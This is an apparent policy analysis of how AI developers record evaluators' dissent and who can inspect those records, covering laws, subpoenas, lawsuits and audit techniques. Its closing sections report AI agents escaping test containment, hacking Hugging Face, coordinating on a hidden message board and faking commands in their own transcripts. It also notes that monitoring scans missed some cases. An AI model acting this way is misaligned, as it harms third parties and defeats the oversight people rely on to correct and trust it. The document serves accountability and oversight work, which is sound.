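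Suppose J realises this and reports the false statements to California's attorney general the next day. The law protects the report but not the email. If the company then dismisses J, and J shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed J for the email alone. That is fairly easy if it has a clear rule and has dismissed others for breaking it, but much harder if managers often sent drafts to the same organisation. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said they had followed the working norms of the time, an argument that could matter in a case like J's.

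J would be safer at Anthropic if the friend belonged to the METR team embedded there, because the company encourages staff to talk to that team. But J would be relying on the company's permission, which it can withdraw. METR's researchers are not "covered employees", whom J may tell under California law, just because they have employee-like access.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53's whistleblower section protects only employees. It doesn't cover a specialist who spends six weeks attacking a model as an independent contractor, though that person may do the same work as an employed evaluator. New York's general whistleblower law or the EU directive would protect the contractor if either applied to the contract.

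Outside evaluators have even less protection in the United States. A METR researcher at Anthropic is not its employee. The federal bill would cover contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays for the work, and METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. A developer is also more likely to retaliate against outsiders by ending their access than by cutting anyone's salary, and the American laws were not designed to address loss of access. The EU directive counts the early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation, which could help a paid evaluator in Europe, though an unpaid evaluator's claim would be more doubtful.

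Federal trade secrets law offers contractors and outsiders a narrow defense. Anyone may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The developer can't win a trade secrets lawsuit over that disclosure, but it can still stop working with the person who made it. The defense doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation of law.

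### What company policy has to cover

The statutes let companies decide how to handle most professional disagreement. An evaluator who thinks a test was too short, a probability estimate too low or a caveat too weak usually can't point to a crime or a specific catastrophe. Legislators have some good reasons for this limit. Judges are poorly placed to decide whether two hours was long enough for a cyber test. If every disagreement gave legal protection, an employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file an objection to protect themselves from dismissal.

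OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, promising not to retaliate against staff who report concerns in good faith. Under its Preparedness Framework, any employee can use that policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company implements it. G's objection could count as a concern about implementation. It fits Anthropic's reporting channel less well, because that channel is for potential noncompliance with the company's safety policy. Anthropic went further on public speech by promising, in the October 2024 version of its safety policy, not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

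The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, comes closer to addressing ordinary dissent. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that staff can challenge decisions about serious risks. This is an example of good practice and does not give an individual evaluator a right to sue.

Where a company promises not to punish dissent may matter as much as how it words the promise. A promise in a staff handbook may be hard to enforce, but a large developer risks a penalty if it breaks a promise in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. Developers could therefore promise in the framework not to punish anyone for a reasoned, good-faith entry in the dissent record, whether or not the entry alleges danger or illegality. Under SB 53, G could then report a broken promise to the attorney general without first proving that the model was dangerous.

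## Who can inspect the record

A developer could keep its promise not to punish dissent and still ignore every objection it receives. Someone with no stake in the dispute has to read the record to find out whether this is happening. The table lists possible inspectors, from closest to the evaluators to most distant.

| Inspector | Who appoints and pays it | What the developer can hold back | Are its findings public? |
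|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | The developer, ideally through its board | Very little | No |
| Board committee | The developer | Nothing in principle, but executives choose what to send | Rarely |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer invites it and sometimes pays | Whatever the contract allows | Usually, after redaction |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The developer | Material the audit does not reasonably need | Yes, with redactions |
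| California verification organization | The developer, if it wants one | Whatever the contract allows | Only if the parties agree |
| European Commission | The public | Information unrelated to compliance, and some legal advice | Mostly not |
| State attorney general | The public | Privileged legal material | Mainly if the state sues |
| Court | The public | Privileged legal material | Often, if the case reaches trial |

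### Internal audit

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to the board rather than to the executives whose work it checks. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI developers should have one. He thought it could find risk management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

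The company's internal audit team would have the easiest access to a dissent record. In the invented case, an internal auditor could open evaluator G's entry on the day G filed it and read the nine logs that afternoon. Trade secrets don't prevent this because nothing leaves the company. The company also normally keeps its legal privilege when its own auditors read a lawyer's memo.

Schuett acknowledged that internal audit costs money, adds friction, has little empirical evidence for its benefits, and depends on having people who are able and willing to find fault. Internal auditors also tend to check whether the company followed a sound process. They could confirm that G received a written answer within a day, but they would need a network security specialist to judge whether a two-hour limit was too short. The developer's own specialists probably work for the team under audit.

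Some developers may soon need an internal audit team anyway. The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have one, though newly listed companies get a year to set it up. Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing, and OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, as Lyn reported in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026). If either lists on that exchange, it will need an audit team, but the rule doesn't require the team to look at model evaluations. The board would have to add that to the team's work.

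### The board committee

Delaware law, which governs the main companies of OpenAI and Anthropic, lets a director inspect a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. A member of a board's safety committee could therefore demand the whole dissent record, including any trade secrets in it.

Directors may not know that there is something to demand, because they meet only a few times a year and mostly read what executives send them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in 2024 that Sam Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's chairman replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety were not behind the board's decision to dismiss Altman in 2023. That finding does not address whether the information he gave the board was accurate.

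OpenAI cannot simply abolish its committee. In 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the company's restructuring after signing a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The agreement does not change how the committee gets its information. To fix this, a developer could have the coordinator send every unresolved objection directly to the committee's chair, along with a count of the objections the company has closed. The committee would still have no duty to tell the public what it read.

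### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can usually publish something, unlike the two inspectors inside the company, but its contract determines whether it can read the dissent record. METR could probably find the record at Anthropic, where it has access similar to an employee's. Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for the record, and OpenAI might refuse on security grounds. Neither evaluator has the job of auditing how the company handles objections.

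More generally, the developer decides when an outside review happens and how deep it goes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The forum wants reviewers to notice when a company dismisses contradictory findings, but its list of documents for such a review includes "testing evidence supporting safety claims" and does not mention objections. A reviewer who received only those documents would have trouble finding what the company had dismissed.

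### Auditors required by law

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of developers of the most advanced AI models. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires these developers to undergo an audit every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

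According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework and reports whether it substantially complied. Latham & Watkins write that the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) adds that this access is subject to security protocols. The law also has rules on the auditor's independence and pay, but the developer still hires the auditor.

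Whether an auditor can inspect a dissent record depends largely on what the developer has promised. If the developer's framework commits it to record and answer every objection, the auditor has to see the record to check compliance. If it doesn't, the auditor could argue that it needs the record to judge the developer's internal governance, which the framework must also cover. The developer could answer that the meeting minutes are enough. Even if the auditor wins that argument, it might find that the developer overruled G badly but still substantially complied.

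The public will see less than the auditor does. SB 315 requires publication of audit results but exempts specified information from the state's freedom-of-information law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that the unredacted information must be kept for five years, which at least gives a later investigator something to compare with the published version.

California has chosen a voluntary system. Under SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the application rules and criteria. Under the bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organization or undergo an audit to operate in the state. The organizations may charge developers market rates, as long as the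 payment doesn't depend on the result.

SB 813 gives these organizations no right to any document, so they would see a dissent record only if the developer agreed. Their annual reports to the state cover their methods, funding and governance, not what they found at a particular company. A related California measure, AB 1405, is meant to create a public state register of AI auditors. A register helps developers find auditors and may help the public spot bad ones, but it doesn't give anyone access to files.

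Developers may still have a reason to use California's system. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit under one of the state's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, so a cautious developer might buy an audit as a partial defense. The agency could make these audits more useful to the public by requiring designated organizations, in its criteria, to ask for recorded objections. SB 813 already lists poor documentation and conflicts of interest as factors to consider when suspending a designated organization.

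The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits that go deeper than either state's law requires. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to promote outside audits and develop standards for them. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They want auditors to examine how a company works as well as its individual models.

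AVERI's proposal has four levels of assurance. An auditor at the lowest level spends a limited time on a particular system and has to take much of what the company says on trust. Verification at the highest level is continuous and should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. An auditor at the lowest level might accept a summary stating that the company resolved all objections, while one at a higher level would want to read the recorded objections and talk to the people who filed them. No developer is close to the highest level, and it may be a long time before anyone knows how to reach it.

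Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company could therefore appoint an auditor, withhold the dissent record and face no legal consequence under the accord.

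### The European Commission and other regulators

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand that any company offering a general-purpose AI model in Europe provide the documentation the Act requires and any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, specify the information and set a deadline. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model and ask for access to the source code. A company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

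The Act does not mention dissent records, but one could easily qualify as additional information. Developers of the models with the greatest risks must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, and G's entry bears directly on whether a two-hour test met that standard. The wording of the request would matter a great deal, however. If the Commission asked for the results of all cyber evaluations, the developer could send a table showing four successes in 40 runs and omit G's objection. The objection would be much harder to omit if the Commission asked for "all written objections to these evaluations, and the replies".

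A company cannot refuse to answer the Commission by citing trade secrets, because the Commission has to keep them confidential. The public may therefore never learn what the Commission read. It is less certain whether a company can withhold legal advice. In competition cases, the EU's courts have protected a company's correspondence with independent lawyers but not the advice of its in-house lawyers. If they took the same approach to the AI Act, the Commission might be able to obtain a memo from a developer's in-house lawyer that the developer could withhold in San Francisco.

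American regulators mostly receive summaries, where a minority view is most likely to disappear. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency management agency and to submit periodic summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. The Federal Trade Commission can demand a company's internal files and has opened an industry-wide investigation, but such investigations can take years, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026).

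### What Alabama asked for

A state attorney general can demand a company's files before proving that it broke any law. Alabama's attorney general used that power in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is the clearest example of an inspector explicitly asking for records of dissent.

Request 8 requires OpenAI to identify all staff and agents who have raised "any concern or complaint" about whether its model tests were safe or secure. Request 9 covers all documents relating to those concerns, so OpenAI would have to produce any dissent record it kept. Request 14 also covers concerns about a lack of safety procedures, which would include an evaluator's complaint that there was no dissent record.

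The subpoena also covers some ways an objection can get lost. OpenAI must produce every earlier version of each document, and a draft that differs by a single edit counts as a separate document. So if G's sentence about the time limit had passed through a head of testing, a lawyer and a communications editor, Alabama could ask to see every stage. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who was responsible for destroying it, and when, how and why it was destroyed.

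Legal privilege is the only ground for withholding documents mentioned in Alabama's instructions. OpenAI must still list each document it withholds, with its date, author, recipients and subject. This list could help the state decide whom to interview, for example if it showed that, a week before the attack, a tester wrote to a lawyer about the isolation of test systems.

However, a subpoena this broad can hurt the people whose objections it seeks. To "identify" someone, OpenAI has to supply their name, home or business address, telephone number and email address. If someone filed an unsigned objection on the understanding that only a trusted keeper knew their name, that name could still end up in a state's files. Developers should therefore promise objectors confidentiality within the company and tell them plainly that a subpoena may override it.

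Request 8 also has no start date and covers any concern about any test. Raising concerns is a safety tester's job, so a complete answer might include most of the department's documents. OpenAI could reasonably ask Alabama to narrow the request, for instance to objections about containing agents during the six months before the attack. The state would be more likely to read the smaller set of documents.

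### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

If a company doesn't cooperate with a subpoena, an inspector needs a judge to enforce it. California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026, asking about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on November 16.

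The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and thwarted the state's investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents. If this description is accurate, OpenAI had already shown all of that material to someone outside the company, and the state had received no internal objections.

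The state acknowledges in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

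OpenAI denies stonewalling. Detrow and Myrow report that the company says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the state. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

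No court has ruled on the allegations. Seven weeks is not long for a large company to search its messages and check them for privileged material, so OpenAI may have meant to send more. But briefings and published reports are a poor substitute for files, because the company decides what goes into them. Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

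Internal objections could matter a great deal to the case. The state claims that the attack was entirely foreseeable and that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. Ignoring a warning is much worse than missing one. If a tester had warned in June that agents could get out, and a manager had replied that the schedule left no time to fix it, a record of that exchange would support the claim that OpenAI ignored the danger. A well-kept record with no such warning would help OpenAI, but an empty record would be weak evidence for either side if staff usually raised their worries by phone.

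The lawsuit could give the state access to these files through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this might produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". If OpenAI claims that a document is privileged, a judge decides whether it is. Trade secrets get less protection because the judge can let the state's lawyers and experts read them while keeping them from the public. A settlement before trial could leave much of the evidence unseen.

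Court orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A judge could also order changes to how the company monitors its agents and appoint someone to check that it makes them. That person would have inside access that the company could not take away, which no inspector of an AI developer has today.

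Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records, according to Detrow and Myrow. In June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena whose subjects included sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, as Lyn reports. The subpoena could cover anything OpenAI's testers wrote about their doubts before the 2025 GPT-4o update. Florida's lawsuit, also untested, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026).

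### Independence and access

The inspectors who see the most are often the ones the developer chose. An internal auditor can read an objection before the release, while it can still affect the decision, but depends on the developer for a salary. California's attorney general is independent of OpenAI, but his office started requesting information only after the attack and says it is still waiting for much of it. Developers have a reason to prefer inspectors they know, since a careless one could leak a valuable method. They also have a reason to prefer lenient ones, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason decided the choice.

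There is good evidence from another field that the way auditors get their work affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

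The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the checks. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging a dispute over a time limit. But auditors in Illinois who want next year's contract face much the same temptation as auditors in Gujarat.

Random assignment would be difficult in AI for now. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and a randomly chosen auditor might not understand the model or might already work for a competitor. A smaller change would be to stop executives from choosing the auditor. At American listed companies, the board's audit committee has to hire the financial auditor and set its pay. A developer could give its safety committee the same role for the Illinois audit. The committee is still part of the company,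 but it has less to lose than the executives if the auditor finds that management ignored an objection.

Once California has designated enough verification organizations, the legislature could strengthen the system by letting the state assign them to developers and collect the fees itself. That would require a new law, and legislators passed SB 813 on the understanding that audits would stay voluntary.

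Until then, staff can do the most to alert inspectors with legal power to files they don't know about. Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it. If an evaluator tells the office that a dissent record exists and gives the entry number, the state can request that entry instead of demanding everything in the hope of finding it. The evaluator should first check whether the law protects this kind of disclosure.

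## How an auditor tests whether the record is complete

An auditor has to start from a source outside the dissent record, such as a list of decisions, a set of drafts or a staff list, and check whether the objections found there also appear in the record. Reading the record alone can't reveal how much is missing, because 12 careful entries look the same whether staff had 12 objections or 50.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) tested hospital records in this way for *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, checking whether hospitals had recorded cases of patient harm that the office had already found. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the office had found 299 such events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered surveys about 266 of the events. They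 had failed to record 49 percent, and for another 16 percent it was unclear whether they had. Someone relying on the hospitals' logs would have seen only the remaining 94 events.

An unreported objection is harder to trace than an unreported injury. The injured patient still has a medical file, but the evaluator's objection may exist only in a draft, a chat message or someone's memory.

### The seven steps

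| Step | What the auditor compares | What suggests a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the decisions | The developer's list of release and threshold decisions with announcements, minutes and deployment logs | A decision missing from the developer's list |
| 2. Match decisions to records | Each decision with its entries and the evaluators' private estimates | Widely spread estimates but no entry |
| 3. Compare drafts | The first full draft of each report with the published text | A warning that disappeared and has no entry |
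| 4. Search comments and messages | Discussion around each decision with the entries | An objection that nobody entered |
| 5. Interview staff and leavers | What people remember with the entries | An objection that someone raised but the record lacks |
| 6. Check the order of events | Dates of answers with the date of the decision | An answer written after the release |
| 7. Check for alterations | The current entries with proof of their earlier content, held outside the company | A mismatch |

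The list of decisions needs care, because an objection to an unlisted decision is unlikely to turn up later. A developer will remember its public releases but may forget choices that nobody treated as decisions at the time, such as letting staff use a model internally, ruling that a small update needs no new tests, or dropping a test from the plan. The auditor should also list decisions to delay, since somebody may have objected to those too.

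A recorded objection may still not have reached the people who should have seen it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had to report 15 of their 94 recorded events to outside authorities but reported only five. If a developer's rules send unresolved objections to a board committee, the auditor should count how many reached it.

To compare drafts, an auditor needs the full version history, including comments marked "resolved", which editing software usually hides. The software can highlight every deletion, and the auditor works out whether each one corrected an error, removed a secret, saved space or weakened an objection. Only deletions that weakened an objection need an entry in the record. A long system card can go through thousands of edits, so it makes sense to start with the summary and the passages about thresholds.

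### How many decisions to check

Examining every draft and message behind every decision may take too long, so the auditor can check a random sample of decisions. If a share p of all decisions have an unrecorded objection, the chance that a sample of n decisions includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 percent, a sample of 59 gives a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 percent.

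If an auditor checks 59 decisions and finds no hidden objections, that is good evidence that fewer than one decision in 20 has one, provided the auditor would recognise every hidden objection. If the auditor would catch only half of them, then even at a rate of one in 20 the checks would find an objection in only 2.5 percent of decisions, so the auditor would need 119 decisions with no objection found to be equally confident.

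Few developers make that many important decisions between audits. Suppose one made 40, of which four hide an objection, and the auditor picks 10. The chance that all four escape is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

so about three audits in ten would find nothing wrong. The auditor would need to examine 21 of the 40 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At that point it is probably better to check all 40, and to spend less time on the minor ones.

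The auditor can examine every decision close to a threshold and sample only from the rest, so that checking the most dangerous release of the year doesn't depend on chance. The auditor should draw the sample, and announce it only after the developer has handed over or frozen the files, so that nobody can alter the chosen ones. If the sample turns up a missing objection, it should be added to the record, and the auditor needs to examine more decisions, because one omission suggests that there are others.

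### Interviews and the objections nobody mentions

The auditor picks interviewees from the full staff list and adds people who have left since the last audit. Former employees may need a written release from their confidentiality agreements before they can speak. Interviews should be private and all about the same length, so that a manager can't work out from the calendar who had a lot to say.

An auditor will learn more by opening the interview with "What would you have changed about this test?" than with "Did you dissent?", because an evaluator may regard a complaint about a time limit as a technical remark rather than dissent. Hospital staff likewise had not considered 46 percent of the missed patient harm events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. OR Manager (2025) reports that 16 percent cited the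 lack of a reporting protocol. The auditor should show the log only after the interviewee has finished.

The overlap between the log and the interviews gives a rough estimate of how much is missing from both. Suppose the log holds 12 objections from the past year, the interviews yield 15, and six appear in both. The log therefore contains six of the 15 objections from the interviews, or 40 percent. If it also contains 40 percent of all objections, the total is 12 ÷ 0.4, or equivalently:

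12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30

The log and interviews together contain 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 different objections, so about nine of an estimated 30 appear in neither. This calculation, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some of the animals in an area and later count the marked ones in a second catch. Software teams use it to estimate how many defects their inspectors have missed. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

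With numbers this small, one judgment can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor decides that two people who complained about the same test were making different points, the overlap falls from six to five and the estimate rises from 30 to 36.

The estimate is also probably too low, because it assumes that logging an objection doesn't make someone more or less likely to mention it to an auditor. A confident evaluator may do both and a frightened one neither. Suppose confident staff have 30 objections, and logging and interviews pick these up independently, giving the 12, 15 and six above. Frightened staff have another 20 that they neither log nor mention. The true total is 50, but the auditor still calculates 30, and would do so even if the frightened staff had 200.

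The estimate can also be too high. Someone who has logged an objection may think the matter is dealt with and not mention it in an interview, which shrinks the overlap between the two sources. The auditor can't directly test for either error with only two sources. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes the same limit for registers of deaths at work.

Auditors can create a false overlap themselves. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Recapture or Precapture?* that people referred from one source to another provide no information about the size of the whole group. If the auditor found three of the six overlapping objections by calling people named in the log, and would not have heard about them otherwise, those three should not count as interview objections. That leaves 12 interview objections and an overlap of three, so the estimate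 becomes 12 × 12 ÷ 3, or 48.

A third source, such as a search of messages, helps but doesn't settle how many objections are missing. Jones and colleagues estimated the number of problem drug users in England from lists of people who were in drug treatment, had been arrested for possession or were on probation. The lists contained 192,551 of these users, and four statistical models that fitted the lists perfectly gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. An auditor should therefore treat the estimate of 30 as a sign that the log is seriously incomplete, and shouldn't report "nine missing objections" as a finding.

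### Searching messages without silencing staff

A message search can find objections that people have forgotten or are afraid to mention. The auditor can start with review comments on the drafts, then search the testing teams' channels for the weeks around each decision. The auditor can also test the search on the 12 logged objections. If it finds traces of only eight, it has missed a third of them, and it probably misses a larger share of the unlogged objections, since people tend to word those more vaguely.

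An obvious objection is that the search will silence the people it is meant to help. Evaluators who know that an auditor may read their messages will discuss their doubts by phone or in a private app instead, and the next audit will find less. The company would also lose the casual arguments in which people work out whether a doubt is justified. Staff at OpenAI would have particular reason to worry, because the company's leak investigation led it to dismiss three safety researchers.

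This is a strong objection, and nobody knows how large the effect would be at an AI company. But employers can generally read work messages already, and a court may order a company to hand them over. The added harm depends mainly on who reads the messages and what can happen to the people who wrote them.

The developer can limit the harm by giving staff a month's notice before a search. During that month, anyone can add an objection without penalty, though the record would mark it as late. The search should cover named work channels and fixed dates, never personal phones. Only the outside auditor should read the results, and the developer should receive only the number of missing objections and their subjects, without names or quotations. The auditor can ask each author privately whether to enter the objection in the record. In a small team, even the subject may identify the author, so the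 auditor will have to hold back some findings until they can be combined with others.

The developer also has to promise not to discipline anyone over what the search finds. It will want an exception for serious matters, such as a plan to steal a model. This is reasonable if the exception is short, staff can read it beforehand, and the auditor rather than the security team decides whether it applies.

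Even with these limits, the auditor should not search messages by default. If the drafts, private estimates and interviews all match the log, a search would probably add too little to be worth the loss of trust. A search is easier to justify when new log entries have suddenly dropped off or the interviews have already turned up several objections missing from the log.

### Dates and alterations

An answer written after the decision can't have influenced it. In the invented case, the order is right: evaluator G received an answer on March 6, and the chief safety officer decided on March 7. The auditor should take the decision date from the approval message or the deployment log, because people may write the minutes days later. An answer dated March 6 that cites a test result from March 9 is an obvious problem. A manager answering nine objections in the last hour before approval is a less obvious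 one.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the entries. In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or remove them, so they correct a mistake by adding another entry. A written rule requiring this is useful, but an administrator with access to the file can usually break it without leaving a trace.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice write a second text with the same fingerprint. Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.

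Suppose the entry containing G's response, "not satisfied", has the fingerprint a91f (real ones are much longer). The next entry therefore begins with a91f. If someone changes the response to "satisfied", the entry's fingerprint becomes, say, 03bc, which doesn't match the start of the next entry. The forger can correct the next entry, but that changes its fingerprint too, so the entry after it no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

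A computer can rebuild the whole chain almost instantly, so the chain is little protection if the developer has the only copy. But if the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every Friday, a rebuilt chain won't match the fingerprint the auditor has. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the entries. It also proves that every entry up to that point existed by that Friday, which makes it much harder to backdate an answer.

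*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a faster system for cases where nobody trusts the log keeper. Auditors challenge the log keeper to prove that a given entry is still there and that the log is consistent with what they saw before. In the paper's tests, the system handled more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second. A developer that records a few dozen objections a year can manage with a simple chain and a weekly email.

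Crosby and Wallach's system protects only entries made before the log keeper becomes dishonest. No such system can show that an entry was true when someone made it, or recover an objection that the coordinator never entered. Giving each objector a signed receipt with the fingerprint of their entry as soon as they file it partly protects against such omissions. If the entry is later missing from the log, the objector can use the receipt to prove that it was left out or removed.

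### Reading an empty log and a full one

An empty log after a single release may simply mean that no evaluator objected. Suppose each of seven evaluators has an independent 20 percent chance of forming an objection worth recording. The chance that none of them does is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent. The chance of no objections across five releases is 0.8³⁵, or about one in 2,500. The 20 percent is a guess, and colleagues' doubts are not really independent, but a developer should still have to explain why its log is empty after five releases.

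Fear is only one possible explanation. Staff may not know the log exists, or may think it is only for accusations of misconduct. The auditor can ask a few of them to show how they would file an objection. If they can't find the form, the developer should fix that before anyone concludes that the developer punishes dissent. Hospitals have slowly become better at recording harm. In 2012, the same inspector general found that they had missed 86 percent of harm events, according to TechTarget.

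A full log is more encouraging, because people evidently use it, but it can still be misleading. For example, a log might have 60 entries, of which 55 concern wording and were closed within a day. If the other five concern whether the tests work and nobody has answered them, the developer could still truthfully report that it had resolved 92 percent of objections. Evaluators may also file trivial entries to meet a quota, or to protect themselves if something goes wrong.

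The auditor should look at what happened to the serious entries rather than count how many entries there are. The auditor should check whether any serious entry led to a new test, a changed sentence or a delay, and whether objectors sometimes say that an answer hasn't satisfied them. If every one of 60 entries records that the objector was satisfied, the auditor should ask some of those people in private whether they agree. A full log can also come from only two or three people, and the auditor can then learn little from it about everyone else.

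### The Hugging Face investigation and the limits of capacity

If each of 40 decisions came with 2,000 messages, an auditor who read 300 an hour would need about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to read the messages alone. The three outside researchers from METR and Redwood who investigated the Hugging Face incident had far more material and far less time. They were studying the behavior of OpenAI's agents rather than dissent among its staff, but they also had to find out whether they had received everything relevant.

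The investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where the team stayed until 10 each night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes how they began in late July with about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI provided about 200 more when they asked. It also gave them all 1.2 million entries from the agents' secret message board, but only late on the final day of what was meant to be a two-day investigation.

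On their second visit, the researchers checked whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated the share at roughly 30 percent. For the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search whose terms the researchers knew.

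In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers identified the likely author of 99. If agents outside the dataset had written 5 percent of the messages, a result that good would occur only about 4 percent of the time. The hospital inspectors used the same method, and a dissent auditor can use it by tracing objections from drafts or interviews back to the log.

The missing transcripts mattered, as a report based on the first two days would have missed two findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked commands in their own transcripts. The team also understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day there, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in The Indian Express.

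Most transcripts were too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, using around $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. An early scan for deception missed the faked commands. A later one found them in 96 transcripts, but METR (2026) notes that this scan still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

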